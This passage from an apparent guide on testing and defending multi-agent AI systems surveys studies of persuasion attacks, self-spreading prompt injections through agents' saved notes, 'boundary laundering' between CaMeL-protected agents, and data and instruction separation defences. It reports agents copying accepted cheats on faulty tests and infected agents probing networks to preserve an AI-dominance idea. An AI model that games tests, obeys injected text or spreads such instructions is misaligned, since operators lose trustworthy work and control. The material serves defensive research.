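An outsider who posts a false notice is usually a leaf, while the ratings firm is the hub. The leaf formula assumes that the hub gives its starting opinion as much weight as the other agents give theirs, but scoring software usually has no opinion of its own. If the hub only averages its inputs (γ = 0), the leaf attacker's share in the six-agent example rises from 0.23 to 0.33, which is slightly higher than the attacker's share in the fully connected layout.

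### How well the model fits AI agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four, six or eight AI agents, including one attacker. They used six language models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 questions from each of two multiple-choice tasks. One task tested common sense, and the other asked which software tool suited a request. The agents first answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading their neighbours' messages and revising their answers. Each time they answered, they reported a probability for each option.

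The researchers instructed the attacker to defend a wrong answer as its own view. The attacker used only ordinary messages, so this is a persuasion attack. "The agent neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions," Samira Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026).

The researchers fitted the parameters of the Friedkin–Johnsen formula to the opinions that the agents had already reported. The agents did not use the formula themselves. The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the formula reproduces the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than the data's average. R² is unrelated to the reproduction number R. Across models and tasks, R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model.

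A flexible formula can fit past data well and still predict new data poorly, so Abedini and colleagues also fitted it to the opinions up to round seven and predicted rounds eight to ten. R² fell but stayed high, between 0.766 and 0.968. However, late rounds are the easiest to predict because opinions have usually almost settled by then. Predicting the rest of the discussion from the first two rounds would be a harder test, and more useful to a defender who wants to intervene in time.

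The layout results provide a separate check. The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one when the attacker was present. It covers only questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the end of a discussion without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate averaged over all the models and both tasks was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected layout and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf.

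These rates are close to the worked shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 only by coincidence. The worked example used round numbers for ψ and w instead of values fitted to the agents. More importantly, a share measures how far the average opinion moves, including the attacker's own opinion, while the success rate measures how many honest agents change their answer. If every honest agent's belief in the wrong answer rose from 5% to 45%, the average would move a long way, but the success rate could still be zero.

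Taken literally, the worked example predicts that the attack never succeeds in the fully connected layout, because honest agents end up only 17% convinced. In the experiment, a third of them switched, presumably because many began less certain or were more susceptible than the example assumes. Theory and experiment can be compared only on the order of the three layouts, which is the same in both.

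The choice of model mattered about as much as the layout. In one set of tests without a defence, the attack's average success rate across the three layouts ranged from 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B. Larger groups generally resisted better, but their advantage was smallest when the attacker was at the hub. Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that lowers the trust weights of agents with poor records.

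### When the calculations fail

The branching estimate soon becomes less reliable in a small ecosystem because the claim runs out of new readers. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R started above 1 but fell below it as the pool of uninfected agents shrank. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold, and recommends estimating R separately for each deployment. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that reuse poisoned skills, points out that a test of five rounds can be too short to show whether a spread will die out or take over.

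The Friedkin–Johnsen formulas can handle any number of agents, but Abedini and colleagues tested groups of no more than eight. The figure of 0.02 for a group of 100 is a mathematical prediction that they have not tested.

The formula was also fitted to the beliefs that agents stated. An agent that reports 60% confidence in a supplier might place the full order or none of it, and the formula does not predict which. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats a change in an agent's stated position and the crossing of a decision threshold as separate results. An assessor should likewise record whether the agent orders or refuses, along with its stated probability.

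According to *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), language models can drift towards particular answers whatever opinions they or their neighbours started with. The standard Friedkin–Johnsen model has no term for this drift, so someone fitting it could mistake a language model's own bias for an attacker's influence. Running the same discussion without an attacker would reveal the drift.

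Connections can change too. An agent may find a new tool halfway through a task, or stop reading a source that has misled it. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) finds that even when the connections stay the same, agents' influence depends on the question. Trust weights fitted to common-sense quizzes are therefore of little use for predicting which agent would prevail in a discussion of Harrow's finances.

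Finally, all of these models treat the truth of the claim as fixed while opinions about it change. But Harrow's payment record did get worse, so its score stopped at 38 instead of returning to 17.

The assessor can add a simple loop to the arithmetic. Suppose every extra point on Harrow's score eventually adds half a point to its payment risk, which has a weight of 0.7 in the score. Each point then adds another 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points. While the notice stays up, the original 24-point rise grows to 24 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 37 points, by the same sum as in the branching estimate. The rise would fade after the notice's removal, because the loop's effect shrinks in proportion to the score. With a cut-off, the effect doesn't shrink in this way, because the lender keeps Harrow's credit low as long as the score is above 35. In that case, the assessor has to recalculate step by step, updating the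 payment record after each decision.

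## Testing how manipulation spreads between AI agents

Formulas for spread need numbers that must be measured by testing, such as the chance that an agent repeats a false claim it has read. Testing agents one at a time can give badly misleading numbers. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 540 invented claims. When questioned alone, no model accepted more than about 9% of the claims. The researchers then put each model into groups of six agents, one of which was told to promote the claim. After ten rounds of messages and web searches, between 34% and 96% of the other agents accepted it, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other.

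A sound test of connected agents has five parts:

- a run without an attacker, for comparison;
- one planted input, at a known place and time;
- a record of every message and decision;
- separate counts of exposure, belief, repetition and action;
- repeats with different models and layouts.

### Comparing runs with and without an attacker

AI systems lose facts and make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, as the news-rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues showed. If a tester had planted a false claim in those articles and attributed every error at the end to the attack, the tester would have overstated its effect. Running the same task without the false claim shows how many errors to subtract.

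The comparison run should differ from the attack run in only one respect. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could make another's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. In the comparison conversations, the first agent discussed the same belief neutrally, so talking about the topic alone couldn't explain the difference between the two sets of conversations.

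They also wanted to know whether it is easier to amplify a belief that the target already considers important than one it considers unimportant. If I is the target's score for the important belief, U is its score for the unimportant one, and the subscripts mark the attack (a) and the comparison (0), the extra effect is

(Iₐ − I₀) − (Uₐ − U₀).

Suppose the scores, on a five-point scale, are 4.8 and 4.2 for the important belief and 3.0 and 2.6 for the unimportant one. The extra effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Without the comparison runs, a tester would see a gap of 1.8 between the two attacks, nearly all of which comes from the target already giving more weight to one topic.

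The comparison at the start of this section is less controlled, because the lone models saw only a question, while the grouped agents could also find articles that the promoting agent had published on a simulated web. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when a whole group accepted a claim in the first round, the articles may have been the main reason. A tester can isolate the effect of the other agents by having a lone agent read the same articles. All 540 claims were false, so the test also needs some true claims about equally obscure things, as an audit of web searches does.

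### Planting one input

A tester who plants a single input can follow its effects through the record. Vaid (2026) used this method in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* to study cheating among agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited code written just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, Vaid placed the same cheat in every group's record and changed only the wording about its acceptance, so any systematic difference in behaviour had to come from that wording.

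Testers should plant inputs that resemble the system's normal messages. Vaid's agents copied another agent's cheat in 48 of 84 cases, but copied the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84. A tester who writes the false message by hand could therefore underestimate the risk. Testers should also use an isolated copy of the system, especially if the input might copy itself.

### Counting exposure, belief, repetition and action

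A false claim can reach an agent without convincing it, and an agent can repeat a claim without acting on it. Here is how the four counts might look in an invented test of 100 purchasing agents:

| Count | What the tester looks for in the record | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The claim appears in the material the agent received | 80 |
| Belief | The agent states the claim as fact, in an answer or in its notes | 40 |
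| Repetition | The agent's own messages contain the claim | 50 |
| Action | The agent refuses the supplier, beyond the number that did so in the comparison run | 8 |

More agents repeat the claim than believe it, because some pass it on without taking a position. The attack success rate can therefore be 50% if the tester counts agents that repeat the claim, 40% if the tester counts those that believe it, or 8% if the tester counts those that act on it. The 8% rises to 10% if only exposed agents are included. The repetition count suits estimates of further spread, and the action count suits estimates of damage.

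In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that agents can adopt an idea without acting on it. A "mind virus" is an idea or goal that makes agents spread it once they adopt it. The researchers instructed one agent in a team of six programming agents to spread such an idea, and counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. When the idea was an ideology of AI dominance over people, infected agents probed the network around their test environment in 1 of 20 trials, although they more often created files to preserve the idea.

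Ideas can also keep spreading after their original meaning is lost. When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along a chain of agents that met in pairs, this happened to some of them. A message about American dominance turned into notes on the type of computer the agents ran on, which would be useless to an attacker. A tester should therefore check what each agent passes on as well as whether it passes something on.

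Asking agents what they believe can influence them, so Seckin and colleagues questioned the target every five turns and then deleted the questions and answers from its conversation history. They also repeated the same questions nine times before the attack to see how much the answers varied without it. Even so, rewording one question changed the result. The target had no money or time to give, so its promises of both were only answers to a questionnaire. A test of a purchasing agent can avoid this problem by giving the agent a simulated budget and recording its orders.

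Whoever judges the results should not know which runs contained the attack. In Vaid's experiments, a program flagged suspected cheats. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the flagged submissions were cheats. After a revision, more than 99% were.

Complete records also help explain odd results. Among the tactics that Seckin and colleagues tested, criticising a belief's opponents seemed surprisingly weak at making the target take sides. This happened because a few agents had confused opponents with supporters.

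### Repeating the test across models and layouts

A model's size and general ability don't reliably predict its resistance to manipulation. Yu and colleagues found that average acceptance rose from 85% in the smallest of three Qwen3 models to 94.5% in the largest. In chain tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. If a company's agents run on several models, the test should include the same mix.

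The Friedkin–Johnsen experiments showed that the layout of connections between agents also matters, but a shared source of information can hide this effect. Yu and colleagues tried three layouts and found that final acceptance of the claim was similar in most models, although the speed differed. All their agents searched the same simulated web, so a claim could reach agents that had no direct connection to its promoter. A tester who changes only the messaging links may leave the most important route open.

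At least some tests need to make ideas pass through one or more intermediary agents. In the programming teams, ideas that spread well when the first infected agent could message everyone usually failed when it had to reach the others through one intermediary. Testing only direct contact would have greatly overestimated how far these ideas could spread.

The number of separate groups matters more than the number of agents. Agents in the same group influence one another, so 12 networks of 256 agents contain 3,072 agents but provide only 12 independent examples of spread. Testers who record the main outcome and sample size beforehand, as Vaid did for all 17 experiments, can't choose whichever result looks best afterwards.

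### Instructions that copy themselves

Researchers first showed in 2024 that prompt injections could spread from agent to agent. In Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, which Hammond and colleagues describe, each compromised agent automatically forwarded the malicious instructions. Morris II spread in a similar way among AI email assistants, using ordinary text. It is named after a 1988 internet worm, a type of software that copies itself from one computer to another.

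Newer agents keep notes between tasks, which gives an instruction a way to return after the original message has gone. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the route:

1. An agent reads an outsider's message in a shared channel.
2. It saves part of the message, or a summary, in its task notes.
3. The agent's software later wakes it on a schedule and loads the notes.
4. The agent follows the saved instruction and posts a message that other agents read.

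The delay makes the cause hard to find. Someone who examines only the messages that arrived just before the harmful action will see nothing suspicious, because the instruction came from the agent's own files. A tester should therefore record every change to an agent's notes and run the test through several scheduled wake-ups.

Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent programs, which they did not name because the developers were still fixing the problem. With no human help after the first message, the instruction reached three agents in a row in each program and crossed from one program to another. An agent with few permissions could also get a more powerful one to act for it. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the instruction in the notes, while turning off file-writing kept the instruction out of the notes but did not stop the spread.

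These experiments took place in closed test systems. Zha and Wang report results for two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old and complied every time. Their results show that the route works, but a newer model might refuse at any of the four steps.

The chain tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues give a better idea of how much the spread depends on the model and its files. They based their setup on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents. OpenClaw gives each agent a file describing its character and goals, and loads it whenever the agent wakes. Agents that saved the self-copying message in this file infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the message again.

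At a transmission rate of 55% per contact, an infected agent needs only two contacts to infect more than one other agent on average (R = 2 × 0.55 = 1.1). At 17%, it needs six. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the message even when it was already in the agent's own goals file, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission in susceptible models. Agents that were busy with a task also spread the message less, often because they forgot to.

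### False claims and a corrupted judge

A model that refuses suspicious instructions may still pass on false claims. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested groups of six agents on 1,317 factual questions. The agents used three different language models and read one another's answers over five rounds. A separate judge checked their claims against outside evidence.

Jamshidi compared a clean run with three attacks, each with and without a defence. Each percentage is the share of the agents' claims that were false and unsupported.

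| Condition | What the attacker controlled | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Coordinated | Two of the six agents | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Seeded | One of the six agents | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| Corrupted judge | The judge, which became too willing to accept false claims | 16.4% | 9.2% |

Corrupting the judge did the most damage, which grew from 8.9% of claims in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. The choice of target may not be the only reason, because that attack also injected 3,140 false claims, compared with 2,720 in the seeded attack and 2,185 in the coordinated one. The three attacks rank in the same order by damage as by number of false claims, so the result doesn't show that attacking the judge is always more effective than attacking an agent.

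The defence combines the judge's checks with two other measures. It disconnects agents whose share of false claims is too high, and it gives each remaining agent a trust weight of

w = 1 ÷ (1 + λH),

where H is the agent's share of false claims in the previous round and λ sets how severe the penalty is. With λ = 5, an agent with 20% false claims would have a weight of 0.5.

The protection is limited because it depends on the judge, which supplies H. If the judge wrongly accepts everything an agent says, H is zero and the agent keeps its full weight. The defence can only have worked in the corrupted-judge condition because the judge still caught some false claims. Jamshidi reports this condition a second time with different figures, a fall from 14.5% to 9.4%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

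Seckin and colleagues' attacks on individual beliefs worked on all six of their measures, including how much money and time the target said it would commit. Amplifying an important belief had a larger effect than promoting an unimportant one, and it also strengthened related beliefs. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model acting as a survey respondent, so the results are weak evidence about current business agents. They do suggest that tests should include false claims about matters important to the agent. For example, a test of an agent told to avoid unsafe suppliers should include some false safety warnings as well as false claims about price.

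Removing the attacker may do little once other agents have stored the claim, so a test that ends at that point will miss any lasting effect. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues withdrew the agent promoting the claim halfway through but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, average acceptance in the two models they tested had changed by less than one percentage point. Sending every agent a correction worked much better, but in one set of tests it still left acceptance at 28%, down from 84%.

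### Cheating that spreads without an outside attacker

Vaid's experiments involved no outside attacker. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but in some teams agents began cheating on their own. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

Teamwork itself did not cause the cheating. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed the sentence from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

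In live teams of gpt-5.6-luna agents, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But the agents that saw a cheat may also have had problems on which cheating was easier. The experiments with planted records avoid that difficulty. In those, seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect is still very large, but the increase is smaller because many agents cheated without seeing an example.

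Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated anyway. The "accepted" label seems to act as permission, but the code itself also shows agents a method that passes the test, and they can still see that method when the label is removed.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not choose which agents had a cheating neighbour, except for those next to the planted cheater, so this gap is weaker evidence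 of causation than the experiments that changed a label.

Cheating did not persist in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. But in a separate experiment, where agents solved two problems in one conversation, the rate of repeat cheating was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

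An attacker might exploit this kind of copying by getting one bad piece of work past an automatic check, without having to persuade any agent of a false claim. Vaid did not test whether an outsider could do this.

### Buying agents in a simulated market

Testers can easily measure what buying agents do by counting what they buy. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay. They tested the customers' agents for vulnerability to manipulation and found weaknesses across models.

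Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, a severe weakness that involved no deception. A fast response gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. In a test of manipulation, a dishonest seller's false claims will look far more persuasive than they are if that seller also replies first, so the tester should vary the order in which offers arrive. A defender should do the same in a real purchasing system, or make the agent wait until it has several offers.

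### How much of Moltbook was human-directed?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and let researchers observe agents from many owners in one place. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which woke them every four hours or more to read and post. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, reports that an assessment of the first 72 hours found 506 prompt injection attempts, most of them from one actor. A success rate can't be calculated from the number of attempts alone.

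It is also unclear how many posts the agents wrote on their own initiative, because people could tell their agents what to post and a security flaw let them post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used timing to try to distinguish the agents' own posts from those directed by people. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person gives instructions at irregular times. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3.

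Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1.0 as human-influenced. Most of the 55,932 agents in the data had posted too rarely to classify. Of the 9,838 with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced, including an invented religion and declarations of hostility to humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

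A 44-hour outage on Moltbook provided a partial check, because every agent then needed its owner to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, so irregular accounts probably did have more attentive owners. But technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly, and a person can write a post for an agent to publish on schedule. Li also found no link between regular timing and promotional content. Timing therefore indicates only roughly who controlled an account, and it is a poor way to tell who wrote a particular post.

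A person directing a thousand agents is still running an influence operation, so it is more useful for a defender to ask whether other agents changed their behaviour. Most of the evidence suggests that they changed little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another or to feedback, and that no agent had lasting influence over the rest. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that won votes. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas on the site, but none were very successful.

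### From test groups to deployed systems

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to spread ideas through its posts. The methods that had worked in their chains of agents did not work there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea until agents stopped passing it on. Ideas spread moderately in one model, but only after the researchers added a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agents' files.

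This is a good reason not to apply a laboratory infection rate to a public forum. But a company's internal agents read direct messages from colleagues, share files and have little reason to distrust either. Those conditions are much closer to the programming teams and shared records in which ideas and cheating did spread, so the lack of a major outbreak on Moltbook is weak evidence of what would happen inside such a company.

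Laboratory results are most useful for identifying the routes by which manipulation spreads and for comparing conditions, because these findings could carry over to other systems even when the measured percentages don't. If an instruction has persisted in one program's task notes, it makes sense to test any other program that loads notes automatically. If an "accepted" label makes agents copy bad work, a company can check what its own software labels as accepted.

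Model rankings carry over poorly from one study to another. When models in Vaid's tests could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but several OpenAI models often did. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different setup and slightly older models, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company choosing a model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which study it used.

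Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, reviewed work published mainly between 2022 and 2025. They judged defences for single language models to be well established, but research on risks from interaction between agents to be largely exploratory. Nearly all the experiments here used tasks and attacks that researchers had designed, with few competing messages and no real money. A company can create more realistic conditions by testing a copy of its own system with its usual traffic, permissions and workload, and can repeat the test whenever it changes a model, a memory file or the rule for accepting work.

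## Separating data from instructions and verifying its source

Many of the attacks in those tests worked because an agent followed instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page the agent opens as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predict what comes next. Nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions and which are data.

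David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the form's contents, so that the contents never run as commands. Phone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so whistling could affect the switches, until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and calls them "inherently confusable".

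Training makes models more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

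### Why wording filters are not enough

Many developers add a filter that looks for suspicious wording. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Detectors built on AI models can fail too. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an automated attack that used knowledge of the defences and repeatedly revised its text succeeded 94% of the time against a detector called PromptGuard and 100% of the time against no defence. This is a worst case, since few real attackers know so much about their target.

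*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail used ordinary code to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits secrets because the developer knows them in advance, but nobody can list in advance the false claims that might arrive about Harrow.

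A filter is still worth running because it stops careless attacks. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failed attempts can reveal them.

### Labelling data and following the label

Information-flow control uses the labels of taint tracing to limit what an agent can do after it has read something untrustworthy, whether or not the model recognises the danger. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

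1. Label every input when it enters, for example as trusted or untrusted.
2. Carry the label through every summary, calculation and message. If any input to a result is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
3. Before each tool call, compare the labels with a written policy, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

Ordinary code performs the third step, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception. The central rule is that the system must never choose a high-consequence action, such as making a payment, based on untrusted data.

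*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a label can also list everyone who could have written the data. When software combines two inputs, it merges their lists. If A and B can write to one document, and B and C to another, then A, B and C could all have influenced a summary of both. The label on Harrow's risk score would therefore list everyone with a notice-site account.

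Labels for confidential data list the permitted readers. When an agent combines data from several sources, the software keeps only the names that appear on every list. In Microsoft's example, an agent working for Alex reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

Strict enforcement would have stopped the pump maker's agent from dropping Harrow automatically, but also from acting on any other score from that ratings firm, including accurate warnings. The pump maker would have to send all those decisions to a person, or declare the scores trusted and accept the risk. To make this choice easier, the ratings firm could publish a separate score based only on payment records. Buyers could then let that score trigger automatic decisions and have a person review anything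 that depended on the news.

Labels also have to stay attached to anything an agent saves in its notes. Zha and Wang propose a defence against the self-copying instructions they demonstrated. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text is labelled untrusted, and the agent can't remove the label. The software doesn't load files with this label while the agent has permission to take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents. In tests on one of their three agent programs, this and three related restrictions blocked every attack they demonstrated.

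### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 build these rules into working agents. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two language models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks the origin of each value, and checks the security rules before every tool call.

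Under this arrangement, an injected command can only change the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. A command in one of the emails might spoil the summary, but it can't add a recipient, because the program fixed the recipient before either model read the emails.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES replaces it with a variable name that the planning model can pass along without reading the data. To get information from the hidden text, the planning model can send a question to a second model that has no tools. It can also open the text, but FIDES then treats the planning model's later decisions as untrusted.

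Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and attacks that plant commands in the data agents read. An undefended agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks, while FIDES with its policies switched on carried out none. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed without attacks. The agent in the middle column checks labels but can't hide untrusted text, so one untrusted email restricts everything it does afterwards.

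| Type of task | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost nearly half of the banking tasks, though some of these losses were intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

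The perfect security result is partly due to how the test was designed. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real defender has to guess where attacks will arrive. They also didn't count attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but a false sentence in a summary would hurt Harrow. They acknowledge that an email could still trick the second model into writing an empty summary.

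*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo injections while completing a comparable number of tasks. But when Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the first model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when the data showed it needed one.

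### Untrusted text between protected agents

Protecting every agent separately does not protect the whole group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all using CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. A user asked them to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted a command in the database, and the database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

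Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team of two or more agents is vulnerable if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The software keeps them separate by rejecting any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output.

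In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, an attack succeeded if the team carried out the attacker's goal. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of 949 test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who adapts. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

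Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps an agent takes. The pump maker's program might include the rule "if the score is above 35, order elsewhere". A false score above 35 would trigger that step without breaking any of CaMeL's restrictions on the program.

Other successors relax or extend the original designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, but with fewer permissions. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Microsoft has added experimental labelling to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and to its software for building agents.

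Microsoft's labels are sent in a separate field alongside the data, so even a bare risk score could have one if the software at both ends supported it. The GitHub labels, however, are coarse, marking everything in a public code repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted, including text an employee pasted in from outside.

### What passes through a structured handoff

A structured handoff removes free text altogether. One agent fills in a fixed form, and the next agent accepts nothing else. Suppose Harrow's attacker adds a hidden command to the false notice, telling any agent that reads it to move its orders to a particular competitor. The news summariser now has to report the notice using only these fields:

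| Field | Permitted values | Result for the false notice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number from the customer's supplier list | Harrow's number |
| Event | None, delay, suspension or closure | Suspension |
| Certainty | Possible, reported or confirmed | Reported |
| Age of the account | A number of days | 7 |

The form blocks the command because no field can hold it. It also preserves the doubt and the age of the account, which the original one-line summary lost. But the word "suspension" still gets through, which is all the attacker needs to raise Harrow's risk score.

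Costa and colleagues rank field types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, a choice among four events carries two, and free text has no fixed limit. They suggest that a policy could let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, because one bit is too small to hold a command. That reasoning works for prompt injection, but one bit is enough to decide whether Harrow gets an order. A designer should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker chose each permitted value. The FIDES results don't show how well typed fields work, because Costa and colleagues left them out of the AgentDojo tests.

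A field's reliability also depends on what fills it in. The notice site's software can supply the account's age from its records. But a language model has to judge the certainty, so a notice that falsely cites an official inspection might lead the model to enter "confirmed" instead of "reported".

### What signatures and identity checks prove

Labels are only useful if the defender knows who wrote each input. A digital signature can help to establish this. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone alters even one character, the check fails. Several related methods use signatures to answer different questions:

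| Method | What a valid check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Someone with the sender's key signed exactly this text | Whether the text is true, and whether a thief used the key |
| Content provenance record | The signers vouched for this account of how they made and edited the file | Whether their account is honest, and whether the content is true |
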